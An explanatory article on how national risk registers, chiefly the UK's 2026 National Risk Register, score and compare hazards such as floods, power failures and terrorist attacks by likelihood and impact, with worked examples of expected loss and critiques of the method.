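# National risk registers: how governments compare hazards by likelihood and impact

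## What a national risk assessment compares, and in what units

In a national risk assessment, a government periodically identifies possible national emergencies and judges how likely each one is and how harmful it would be. A national risk register is a published version of the results. The latest British one, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is the external version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The National Risk Register (NRR) came out in July 2026 with a short companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026), which counts 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. They include a pandemic, a terrorist attack in a public place, a national power failure, heavy snow and the loss of satellite services.

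Specialists measure different hazards in different units, such as infections, megawatts or homes without water. A national risk assessment rates them all on two common scales, likelihood and impact, so that officials can compare them.

Departments, local planners and ministers all use the assessment. In the UK, a department or other public body owns each risk and must assess it, according to *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) by the Cabinet Office, the central government department that runs the exercise. Departments and local planners then draw up response plans and build the means to carry them out, according to *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the NSRA's method. Ministers use the assessment to inform strategy. In *National Risk Assessments*, an essay for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Lidén (2021) notes that the UK's National Security Strategy has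 been based on the NSRA since 2010, and that the Dutch government requested its 2019 assessment expressly to inform a new security strategy.

Most of the practical response happens locally. England has 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies. Each produces a register for its own area. Lincolnshire gives priority to North Sea surges, and Gloucestershire gives priority to the cyber security of local services. Businesses are the other intended readers. For example, the UK Government advises them in its guide to plan for long staff absences in a pandemic and to check that critical sites have working generators.

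### Origin and spread

Fuel protests and then severe autumn floods disrupted Britain in 2000, and foot-and-mouth disease broke out among its livestock in 2001. These emergencies, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the United States, persuaded the government that its civil protection law was out of date. The law dated from the mid-twentieth century and treated civil protection as defence against attack by a foreign power. Parliament replaced it with the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

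The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment somewhere in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Police, fire and ambulance services, councils and health bodies must assess the risk of such emergencies in their area, plan for them and publish a community risk register. Events also had to meet this definition to be included in the national list. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) reported that about 80 types of event met it, and that about 40 more were on a reserve list because experts thought they might meet it later.

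The first public register appeared in August 2008, and nine more have followed. Lidén counts the British and Dutch assessments of 2007 and 2008 as the pioneers. The European Union issued guidelines in 2010 that drew on these and other national efforts. From 2015, it required every member state to submit a summary of its national risks every three years. The guidelines follow an international standard for risk management that is intended to suit any organisation and any type of risk.

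The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, also adopted the practice. Its 2014 recommendation asks governments to understand a critical risk as the combination of an event's likelihood and its potential for consequences of national significance, a description the OECD still uses. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) compared the assessments of twenty member countries. A later OECD review, *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, found that publishing a register, an exception in 2016, had become common. In March 2025, the European Commission made a comprehensive risk assessment for the whole EU the first key action of its preparedness strategy, according to the Council of the EU.

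Countries still disagree about which risks to include. Portugal deliberately leaves out risks with an international dimension, an approach the OECD calls unique. When Lidén surveyed European assessments, most omitted military risks, partly because military intelligence is secret. The Dutch and Finnish assessments included them.

### From an event to a point on a chart

British practice long divided emergencies into hazards, which are accidents and natural events, and threats, which are malicious attacks and are also called malicious risks. Assessors have records and models for a flood, but for an attack they have to judge what a potential attacker wants to do and can do, and how vulnerable the target is.

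Assessors have to specify how much flooding or what sort of terrorist attack they mean before they can estimate its likelihood, so they write a scenario. The UK uses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk after highly unlikely variants are excluded. The river flooding scenario is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. According to Cabinet Office guidance on the NSRA, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every department is held to this rule because the exercise might otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

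Likelihood is the chance that the chosen scenario happens at least once in a stated period, the assessment period. The length of the period changes the number. If an event has probability *p* in any one year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

so a flood with a 1% chance each year has a chance of about 4.9% over five years and 2% over two. The UK uses five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones, on the ground that threats change faster.

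Impact is the harm the scenario would do. Choosing units is harder here, because different kinds of harm cannot simply be added together. The UK scores impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. Most break down further. In the NSRA guidance, human welfare covers deaths, injuries and evacuations, among other things, essential services range from transport to personal finance, and the behavioural dimension includes public outrage. Assessors score each indicator from zero to five according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm.

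Those scores are the common unit. If a certain number of deaths and a certain sum of money both score four, the scale treats the two losses as equal, which is a judgement someone had to make. In a 2012 study that Lidén summarises, Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty objected that governments presented their assessments as objective and glossed over the political decisions, limited information and scientific uncertainty behind them. Common scales can still be useful, but a different and equally defensible set of thresholds could produce a different ranking.

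One event on a list may be a thousand times as likely as another, and may kill a thousand times as many people. On a linear scale with room for the largest values, most of the others would crowd together near zero, so assessors measure likelihood and impact in logarithmic bands, where each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. Each step on the UK's 2015 likelihood scale was a tenfold increase, while each step on the present scale is about fivefold. Broad bands also suit imprecise evidence, since experts who could not defend a figure of 3% may still agree that the likelihood is between 1% and 5%.

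A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood bands on one axis and impact bands on the other, and each risk occupies one cell. The Cabinet Office also divided the grid into red, amber, yellow and green zones in the NSRA guidance. A red risk was likely to need its own plan, while planners could rely on generic preparations for many of the others.

This method suits acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. It works badly for chronic risks, which are continuing problems that erode security, the economy or way of life, usually over years, and don't occur at a single moment. The NSRA guidance recast these problems as events so that they could be included. The scenario for modern slavery, for example, would be an increase over a specified time. In July 2025 the UK government published a separate *Chronic risks analysis* with 26 entries, including climate change, antimicrobial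 resistance and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence. Departments responsible for acute risks must still show how chronic risks make the acute risks worse.

### Expected loss, and two uses for one list

A matrix shows likelihood and harm side by side. Expected loss combines them, by multiplying probability by harm:

expected loss = *p* × *h*

In an invented example, a river flood has a 10% chance of happening over five years and would kill 200 people, so its expected loss is 0.10 × 200 = 20 deaths. An epidemic has a 1% chance of happening over the same period and would kill 5,000, so its expected loss is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 deaths. The epidemic's expected loss is two and a half times the flood's, even though the flood is ten times as likely. The 50 deaths are an average over possible futures, not a forecast, because there is a 99% chance that the epidemic doesn't happen.

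Expected loss is likelihood times harm, or *p* × *h*. If each step on either axis of the matrix multiplies the value by the same factor, risks with equal expected loss lie along a diagonal, because one step down in likelihood cancels one step up in harm. This follows from log(*p* × *h*) = log *p* + log *h*.

Whether a government needs this number depends on what it wants from the assessment. Governments want to know which capabilities to prepare and which risks deserve the most money and attention. The NSRA guidance does not separate these two purposes when it describes the assessment as a "strategic planning and prioritisation tool".

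When governments prepare capabilities, the consequences of an emergency matter more than its cause. A hospital generator is equally useful after a storm, an act of sabotage or a technical fault. The UK Government therefore prepares for the consequences that many risks share, and maintains national stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any emergency. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* similarly links the treatment of risks to "capability-based planning". A single demanding scenario works well for this purpose because it gives planners a definite size for a stockpile. The scenario has to be worse than an average year, or the preparations would fail in a bad one, but milder than the worst imaginable event, which would cost more to prepare for than any government will pay.

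The question about money is different. The OECD put it in the foreword to its 2018 study: how can governments invest finite resources most efficiently, given that they cannot prevent everything and must trade one kind of disaster against another? The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* starts from the same constraint, that budgets can never match the entire range of possible risks. To answer, a government needs some idea of the total harm to expect from each risk, and a scenario is only one point taken from a whole distribution of outcomes. Suppose the two invented hazards can also strike in other sizes, and that at most one size of each occurs in the five years:

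| Hazard | Version | Chance in five years | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Planning scenario | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Flood | Severe | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| Epidemic | Mild | 5% | 500 | 25 |
| Epidemic | Planning scenario | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |
| Epidemic | Severe | 0.1% | 200,000 | 200 |

Over all the outcomes, the flood's expected loss is 25 deaths and the epidemic's is 275, or eleven times as many. On the planning scenarios alone, the epidemic looked only two and a half times as bad as the flood. The planning scenario captures four fifths of the flood's expected loss but less than a fifth of the epidemic's, because most of the epidemic's expected loss comes from a version that planners would probably set aside as too unlikely. Yet that version has a 0.1% chance of happening over five years, or about 1 in 5,000 a year, which is about twenty times the minimum of 1 in 100,000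 that the NSRA guidance generally required for a risk to enter the assessment.

The choice of entries causes a similar difficulty. According to guidance the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, officials might leave out a risk because its impact resembled that of a more likely one. This is sensible for a planner. If five rare faults could each black out the country, one blackout scenario is enough to decide how many generators to buy. But a minister deciding how much to spend on preventing blackouts needs the combined chance of all five.

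Even with a complete set of expected losses, a government could not set its budget without also knowing how much harm each pound would avert. A large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a smaller one that is cheap to reduce, though it might well deserve more research.

A high ranking does not guarantee investment. Lidén points out that before COVID-19, the UK, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark had all identified a pandemic as the most serious type of risk in their assessments. The OECD nevertheless concluded that the pandemic revealed "a clear gap" in how governments used such results to prioritise investment in preparedness and risk reduction.

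## The UK National Risk Register: how a hazard gets its place on the matrix

River flooding is risk 53b in the 2026 register. On the matrix, its impact is rated significant, the fourth of five bands, and its likelihood is 1% to 5%. It was in the same cell in the previous edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), where it was numbered 51b. The government publishes a separate entry for river flooding, which it does not do for every risk, so readers can see most of the steps behind its position.

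### From proposal to scenario

Officials draw up the list of risks by consulting departments, the devolved governments, government scientists, partner agencies, academics and industry. A risk qualifies for the public register if it would substantially affect the UK's safety, security or critical systems at a national level. One department then takes charge of it. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report on the previous year's plan, gives this role to the department that deals with the subject day to day, because it has the most relevant expertise, relationships and powers. For river flooding, this points to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. According to *Fluvial flooding*, the Cabinet Office's 2023 online version of the entry, that department and the Environment Agency would lead any England-wide coordination.

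The reasonable worst-case scenario begins with two weeks of rain, after which a large urban area floods at night. The flooding may consist of many local floods or several simultaneous regional ones, and melting snow may add to it. Rivers rise over the defences, and some banks and walls give way. People are killed and injured, and a large number have to leave their homes, many of whom need help to do so. The flooding disrupts water, electricity and telecommunications. Farmland probably stays contaminated for a long time, and recovery takes more than two years.

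The entry also describes a milder version, in which the defences fail in fewer places, and a worse one, in which severe surface water flooding hits ground that is already saturated. Planners consider such variations, but only the main scenario is plotted on the matrix.

Coastal and surface water flooding have separate entries. Assessors add a scenario when its impact would be substantially different or it would need different planning, and warning times for floods vary widely. Forecasts would show the risk of the coastal flood five to seven days ahead. For river floods, forecasters aim for at least three days' warning. In the surface water scenario, exceptionally heavy rain falls on one metropolitan area, and the places most at risk would get only 6 to 24 hours' warning.

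### The likelihood estimate

The department next estimates the chance that the scenario happens at least once in five years. For river flooding, the estimate is between 1% and 5%. If the years are independent, the annual chance is between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 100.

Nobody can read a probability like that directly from historical records. The UK Government's *Estimating potential economic costs of flooding* explains that in most places these records are incomplete and include no flood that rare. England's national flood risk assessment therefore simulates hypothetical floods, including very rare ones that could be catastrophic. Its cost estimates change whenever the data on flood hazard or the number of exposed properties change. The register describes its own method in general terms, citing data, modelling and expert analysis, and its river flooding entry does not name the model behind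 the figure.

The figure's meaning is also somewhat ambiguous. No real flood will match the scenario in every detail, so the estimate makes sense only as the chance of a flood of roughly that severity. The published method does not specify how close the match has to be.

Departments estimate the likelihood of malicious risks differently, but convert the result to the same five-point scale.

### Scoring the harm

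Assessors then score the flood from zero to five on each of the seven impact dimensions. They concentrate on harm within the UK, even for events that happen abroad. In addition to the scores, they describe in words how the flood would affect vulnerable people.

The 2025 register includes the likelihood scale and three examples of impact scales:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact label | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
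|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The casualty bands overlap slightly, presumably by mistake, so an event with 17 casualties could score either one or two. The top likelihood band starts as low as 25% because the government regards everything in the assessment as fairly unlikely.

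The 2026 edition appears to keep these scales. The UK Government's guide to it has the same likelihood bands and impact labels, but omits the figures for deaths, casualties and cost. Those figures have probably not changed either, because the Cabinet Office is still reviewing the whole method and will not apply the lessons until 2027.

The scales imply an exchange rate between lives and money. The boundary between scores one and two is about 8 deaths or £10 million, which equates one death with £1.25 million. The boundary between four and five is 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, or £10 million per death. The rate doubles at every step because the death bands widen fivefold each time and the cost bands tenfold. This is more likely to be a side effect of round numbers than a deliberate judgement about the value of a life, but it affects the ranking, because financial losses count for more relative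 to deaths in small emergencies than in very large ones.

Each step up the matrix's impact scale means about five times as many deaths and ten times the cost, and each step up the likelihood scale means about five times the likelihood. If one risk is a step higher in impact than another but a step lower in likelihood, the two have roughly equal expected deaths, but the higher-impact risk has roughly twice the expected cost.

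Two risks plotted in the same place within a cell can have very different expected losses. If both have a likelihood of 1% to 5% and each would kill between 201 and 1,000 people, one could have an expected loss of about 2 deaths (0.01 × 201) and the other of 50 (0.05 × 1,000).

### How seven scores become one

The matrix has only one impact axis, so the seven scores have to become a single number, but neither the 2025 register nor the 2026 guide contains a formula for this. The UK Government writes only that the scores "are then combined to provide a single overall impact score" in the register, and describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions in the guide.

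The choice of formula makes a large difference. A hypothetical flood might score four for essential services and the economy, three for human welfare and the environment, two for behaviour, one for security and zero for the international order. It would be a limited risk if rated by its average score (17 ÷ 7, or about 2.4), but a significant one if rated by its maximum of four.

The 2026 wording suggests that the overall impact score is the highest of the seven dimension scores, or close to it, and one change between the editions supports this. The impact score for a failure of the water supply rose from one in 2025 to five in 2026, which the government attributes to much greater effects on essential services than it had expected. Under a simple average, one dimension out of seven can raise the overall score by at most five sevenths of a point. Other dimensions may also have risen, but a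 four-point jump would be hard to explain unless the worst score counted for much more than the rest. The review of the method has not yet taken effect, so the guide probably describes the existing rule more clearly rather than introducing a new one.

This kind of rule suits emergency planners. A hospital without water is in serious trouble even if the same event does no damage to Britain's standing abroad, and averaging the scores would hide that. But a risk that scores five on one dimension looks the same as one that scores five on all seven. The public entry for river flooding gives only the overall score, so readers cannot tell which dimension put it in the fourth band.

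### Expert challenge and confidence

Before the scores become final, government specialists and outside experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review them. Their job is to correct or add to the department's information, point out uncertainties and resolve inconsistencies in how departments have scored impact. This last task matters because each department scores its own risks, and one might give a four where another would give a three.

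For the 2022 assessment, the Cabinet Office set up review groups. Some dealt with one theme, such as cyber risks. Others examined one type of impact, such as environmental harm or loss of essential services, across different risks. Flood specialists could therefore review a river flood, while another group compared its power cuts with those from other causes. A separate group considered how the scenarios would affect vulnerable people. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, now do this work.

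Assessors also give each likelihood and impact score a confidence rating. The rating depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside factors that could change the result, such as events in other countries. On each risk's small chart, lines extend from the dot to show the uncertainty.

The lines showing uncertainty can be long. The government puts the likelihood of a failure of digital systems, a new entry in 2026, anywhere between 1% and more than 25%, and the impact between moderate and catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. That range covers three of the five bands on each axis, or nine of the matrix's 25 cells. On the main matrix, the risk appears as a single dot in the middle of this range, and its position looks as certain as any other. Anyone comparing two risks also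 needs their individual charts, because the uncertainty about each may be much greater than the distance between their dots.

Once officials have placed river flooding on the matrix, they use the scenario to decide what a response would need. The entry lists temporary barriers, mobile pumps, help from other areas and the armed forces, and more than 100 specialist flood rescue teams. The government then checks its preparedness through an internal exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, which compares 23 response capabilities with the demands of the worst-case scenarios. In 2026, it for the first time set up a dedicated team to challenge the results.

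### What the public version leaves out

The NRR is less detailed than the classified NSRA. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote in the register's foreword that the government had excluded information only for a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. Some highly sensitive areas do not appear at all.

Even for river flooding, which is not a malicious threat, the public scenario contains few numbers. It refers to "a large number of people" who need evacuation and "a substantial number" of properties without power. Local planners can prepare for the kinds of problem it describes, but outsiders would not have the figures to check whether the flood should be rated a four.

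Officials plot the most sensitive risks on the matrix in groups. Each group contains risks that have a similar theme and call for similar capabilities, and its position is the average of their likelihood and impact scores. This grouping dates back to at least 2015, when the UK Government put terrorist attacks on crowded places into one category instead of showing each one's position.

An average of scores can be misleading. Suppose a group contains a very unlikely, catastrophic risk (likelihood one, impact five) and a common, minor one (likelihood five, impact one). The average is three on both axes, so the dot sits in the centre of the matrix, where neither risk belongs. Because the bands are logarithmic, the average also understates the harm. If one attack would kill 5 people and another 2,000, their impact scores for deaths are one and five. The average score of three corresponds to between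 41 and 200 deaths, but the average number of deaths is about 1,000.

Averages also make changes hard to interpret. In 2025, the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from four to three. The dot covers several scenarios, and the register describes attacks on gas, electricity, fuel and nuclear sites separately. All of them may have become somewhat less likely, or a single reassessment may have pushed the average just below the point where it rounds up to four. Readers cannot tell from the public version which of these happened.

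The matrix therefore has fewer points than the register has risks. The 2025 edition covers 89 risks, but its matrix has 70 points. The 2026 edition covers 95, and the matrix in the guide has 73. Grouping explains part of the difference. Some risks also have a written entry but no point. In the 2025 edition, this was true of a conventional attack on the UK mainland.

### The July 2026 edition

The 2026 edition contains 95 risks, 8 of which are linked scenarios. The matrix has exactly eight extra versions that share a number with another risk, as the three kinds of flood do, so these seem to be the linked scenarios.

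According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the press release for the new edition, the government added seven risks and removed one. Seven additions and one removal would take the total from 89 to 95, as expected. However, the press release and the guide between them describe eight risks as new:

- interference in the democratic process
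- failure of digital systems
- disruption to data infrastructure
- cyber attack on data infrastructure
- cyber attack on water infrastructure
- cyber attack on police systems
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

One of these may have replaced or revised an older entry. Several reflect real events. The digital failure entry draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and the entry for a cyber attack on water follows reports of attacks on that sector. The government removed the entry for disruption of Russian gas supplies to Europe because the UK now relies less on Russian gas. It had updated the scenario for that risk only a year earlier.

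Two risks, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply, have a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5% to 25%. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), a commentary for business continuity professionals, identifies these as the most severe. Terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places are the only entry with significant impact and a likelihood above 25%. A national power failure is catastrophic but less likely than a pandemic or a water supply failure.

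River flooding is in the same cell of the matrix as the other two kinds of flood, heatwaves, a failure of the gas supply, conventional attacks on infrastructure and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. Common scales are meant to allow comparisons between such different risks, although some of the likelihoods in this cell cover five years and others cover two.

In 2026, 26 of the register's 73 points were in the top two impact bands, up from 20 of 70 in 2025. Some of the increase came from new entries and the rest from higher scores for old ones. For example, the 2025 register rated accidental disruption of satellite services as moderate in impact, with a likelihood of 0.2% to 1%. A year later it was rated significant, with a likelihood of 5% to 25%, so its estimated likelihood had risen at least fivefold. This does not necessarily mean that Britain has become that much more dangerous.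 The government attributes the changes in the edition to new circumstances, a better understanding of the risks, and its own efforts to reduce them, and the matrix does not show which of these moved a given point.

### Rolling reassessment

Officials completed the assessment behind the 2023 register in 2022. They have since moved to a rolling process, reassessing individual risks as often as new evidence requires. The 2025 edition contained the first batch of these reassessments. It lists changes to eleven entries, but only three received a new score: attacks on infrastructure, disruption to global oil trade routes, and African swine fever. For the others, officials mostly rewrote the scenario or its variations.

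The 2025 text on river flooding, which was not among the eleven, was almost word for word the same as in 2023. The 2025 entry for cold weather still described a change to health alerts in the summer of 2023 as yet to happen.

Because officials reassess risks on a rolling basis, the matrix can show a new estimate beside one that is several years old, and the dots are undated. Reassessing every risk together would avoid this, but a risk that had changed sharply would then have to wait for the next full round. Under the rolling process, a date on each entry would help readers judge which comparisons are still valid.

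The current review could change the method more fundamentally. The Cabinet Office intends to incorporate its guidance on vulnerable people, check that the analysis is robust and consider several scenarios for each risk. Scoring three scenarios for a flood, for example, would give ministers at least a rough idea of the range of outcomes.

### Risks that have happened

In its 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office lists incidents from the previous year that needed a response across government:

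- drought and repeated heat in the summer of 2025
- the attack on a Manchester synagogue in October 2025
- storms Chandra, Goretti and Ingrid in January 2026, which caused widespread failures of utilities
- the conflict in the Middle East
- an outbreak of meningitis B in Kent
- the terrorist attack in Golders Green, in London
- an outbreak of hantavirus on the ship MV Hondius in May 2026, after which the government helped to evacuate more than 20 British nationals
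- record heat in June 2026, when the temperature reached 37.3°C in Suffolk

Most of these incidents were types of emergency already in the register. That is some evidence that the register covers the right subjects, but it does not test the probabilities. The Cabinet Office does not match the incidents to entries or record whether any of them was as bad as the reasonable worst case. The evacuation of about 20 people from a ship is an infectious disease incident, but a small one on the register's scale.

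The list does not mention river flooding, but that is no evidence against the estimate. If the true chance of the scenario is between 1% and 5% every five years, there is an 81% to 96% chance that it will not happen in twenty years. Nobody could check a single entry of this kind within a normal career. A fair test would combine many entries, since twenty independent risks with a 5% chance each should produce one occurrence every five years on average. It would also need a rule, set in advance, for what counts as an occurrence.

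The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. That is reasonable for the scenarios, which officials choose because they are demanding, but less so for the likelihood scores. A 1% to 5% chance of something happening within five years is a forecast, and the government could record how such forecasts turn out.

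## Terrorism beside power and water failure: comparing attacks with accidents

A terrorist attack in a public place, a national power failure and a loss of drinking water are all near the top of the 2026 matrix. Officials estimate the likelihood of the attack over a shorter period and by a different method than they use for the two failures, then plot all three on the same axes.

### Three scenarios

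The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) has separate entries for two kinds of attack on crowds. In one, a bomb goes off in a dense crowd, indoors or outdoors, and could also kill people through fire, smoke or the collapse of a building. In the other, attackers with firearms or simpler weapons such as knives move through a venue or public space looking for victims. Officials expect hospital delays for several weeks and some harm to tourism and local businesses. They list key assumptions for the power and water failures but not for these attacks.

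The power scenario is a total failure of the National Electricity Transmission System, which carries electricity across Great Britain. Officials assume it happens in winter, when demand is high. Everyone without a backup generator loses mains power instantly and without warning. The failure disrupts telecommunications, water, sewage, fuel and gas, and causes deaths. Engineers could reconnect small pockets of customers within hours and a large share of demand within a few days. Full restoration could take up to seven days, although some critical services might need several months, depending on the damage.

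Great Britain has never had a nationwide power failure, so officials look abroad for examples. The 2025 edition of the UK's National Risk Register mentions a failure in South America in 2019. For the 2026 edition, the UK Government also drew on the voltage surge that cut off power to much of Spain and Portugal in 2025.

The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, the online version of the older entry, describes a regional scenario in which one or more treatment works fail. The piped supply stops suddenly, or the water becomes unsafe to drink even after boiling. Schools, hospitals and prisons struggle until the water returns or other supplies arrive. Officials assume that the water company can reroute little water from other works.

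| | Attack in a public place | National power failure | Loss of drinking water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment period | Two years | Five years | Five years |
| Likelihood, 2025 | Over 25% | 1–5% | No higher than 1–5% |
| Likelihood, 2026 | Over 25% | Under 5% | 5–25% |
| Impact, 2025 | Moderate | Catastrophic | Minor |
| Impact, 2026 | Significant | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The attack's scores are averages over a group of scenarios. Five is the highest likelihood score, so an average that rounds to five means at least half the scenarios have a likelihood above 25%.

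Its impact score is harder to explain. The government's examples include the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people, the 2017 London Bridge attack, which killed 8, and the 2020 Reading attack, which killed 3. On the register's scale for deaths, these would score two, one and one. A score of four requires more than 200 deaths, and no attack in a British public place has killed that many in the past twenty years. If the chance of such an attack had been above 25% in every two-year period, the chance of twenty years without one would have been under 6%.

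The threat may have grown, but more likely much of the score comes from something other than deaths. Public outrage counts towards the behavioural dimension, and an attack can also be expensive or put heavy demands on the police. A bombing that killed 20 people might therefore outrank an industrial accident that killed 100. Many people might agree with that ranking, but the matrix doesn't show the reason for it.

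### From intent to a percentage

Assessors combine their judgements of intent, capability and vulnerability into one percentage for the likelihood of an attack. The government says they balance intent against the other two, but has not published a formula.

The simplest formula for the likelihood of a successful attack would multiply three probabilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a group decides to attack a particular railway station within two years. If it does, there is a 30% chance that it can assemble the people and weapons, and then a 50% chance that it gets past the station's defences. The likelihood is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. If new guards halve the group's chance of getting past the defences, the likelihood falls to 3%.

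Assessors express the result on the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks*, a news report on the 2023 edition, describes the yardstick as a way to translate percentages into words that people understand more easily. It gives each term a fixed range, so that "likely" means the same thing to every analyst and reader. The register matches these terms to its own scores:

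| Yardstick term | Chance | Register score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Highly unlikely | 5–25% | 4 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 5 |
| Realistic probability | 40–50% | 5 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 5 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 5 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 5 |

The guards in the example would change the attack from "highly unlikely" to a "remote chance", and its score from four to three.

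The yardstick has only one term for likelihoods below 5%, a range the register divides into three scores. An analyst who calls an attack a remote chance has therefore not said enough to place it on the matrix, because its likelihood could be 4% or a hundredth of that. Someone has to supply a more precise number, and the published method does not explain how. Above 25%, the register has one score for a range the yardstick divides into five terms. An attack with a 26% chance gets the same score as one that is almost certain, so the expected loss from attacks in public places could be nearly four times as high as a reader would calculate from the bottom of the band.

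Officials do not always seem to use likelihood terms in the yardstick's sense. In the 2026 guide, the UK Government calls a total failure of the electricity network "highly unlikely", which means 5% to 25% on the yardstick, but its matrix puts the likelihood below 5%. In the 2025 entry for a terrorist attack on a ship, officials call an attack in UK waters "unlikely". If they mean the yardstick term, the chance of such an attack within two years is at least one in four, although none has ever happened, according to the same entry.

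### Two years against five

The unequal assessment periods matter more than the wording. If the annual chance is constant, and an event has probability *P* of happening at least once in *n* years, its annual chance is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

Applied to the register's bands, this gives two different sets of annual chances:

| Likelihood on the matrix | Annual chance, accident or natural hazard (five years) | Annual chance, attack (two years) |
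|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |

An attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in any one year as an accident at the same point on the likelihood axis. The likelihoods in each band are about five times those in the band below, so this difference is more than half a band.

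The 2023 edition put a national power failure in the same cell of the matrix as a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The Record reported that both were rated catastrophic, with a likelihood of 1% to 5%. The matrix made them look about equally likely, but the annual chance was 0.2% to 1% for the power failure and 0.5% to 2.5% for the attack.

The difference can also change a score. An attack with a 12% chance over two years scores four. At the same annual rate, its chance over five years would be about 27%, which scores five. Attacks in public places have a likelihood above 25% over two years, which would become above 51% over five.

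Extending a two-year estimate for attacks to five years would mean assuming that attackers' intentions and capabilities stay the same, and officials chose the shorter period to avoid that assumption. Converting the five-year estimates for accidents to two years would be safer. A power failure with a 1% to 5% chance over five years has about a 0.4% to 2% chance over two, if the grid's failure rate is steady. The government could publish a two-year figure for every non-malicious risk without making any new judgement about terrorists or hostile states.

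Likelihood is the chance that a scenario happens at least once, so two attacks in a period count the same as one. Converting the periods would not solve this problem with frequent risks. It matters more for attacks on the public than for a national blackout. Two national blackouts within five years would be extraordinary, but the government's list of major incidents for the past year includes attacks in Manchester and Golders Green.

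### Attackers who adapt

Even when both are assessed over the same period, the likelihood of an attack differs in kind from the likelihood of an accident, because terrorists can adapt to defences. If engineers strengthen one power line, a storm is no more likely to hit another, but terrorists can look for an easier target, wait, or change their weapons. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends partly on what the defenders do, including how they respond to the risk assessment.

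In the station example, guards reduced the likelihood of a successful attack from 6% to 3%. But suppose the group notices the guards and turns to a shopping centre, where it has a 40% chance of success. The likelihood of a successful attack somewhere is now 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 4.8%, so the guards have reduced the total risk by a fifth. Someone who assessed only the station, and assumed the group's plans were fixed, would think the guards had halved it.

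Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox made a broader version of this objection in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2011. They argued that methods for estimating the risk of engineering failures can mislead people who apply them to terrorism, because attackers gather information and compare their options before they act. Even well-trained, unbiased experts can give the wrong probability if the attacker knows something they don't. For example, experts might reasonably give an attack on a building a 10% chance of success, while an attacker chooses that building because he has found an unlocked door and knows the chance is far higher. Brown and Cox recommended decisions that hold up across a range of possible attacker beliefs, instead of decisions optimized for the defender's best estimate.

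In 2010 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis. The department treated risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. This is close to the British method, since threat covers intent and capability, and consequence is what the register calls impact. The council thought this was a sensible way to organise information but questioned whether it could support decisions, because nobody had tested the validity and reliability of the results.

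The main reply is that planners need a common scale anyway. The UK government says it scores both kinds of risk from one to five "to allow like-for-like comparison". Ministers have to divide money between counter-terrorism and flood defences whether or not anyone gives them a likelihood for each. Without explicit estimates, they would rely on unstated ones, which nobody could challenge. Governments could keep malicious risks separate, as Switzerland does, but they would still have to decide how to split the budget.

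This reply is strongest for emergency response. A city needs ambulances and trauma surgeons after a bombing whether the chance of one was 20% or 40%, and they are still useful if the attackers choose a different street. The reply is weaker when a government uses the scores to decide which targets to protect, because protecting one target changes the likelihood of an attack on the others.

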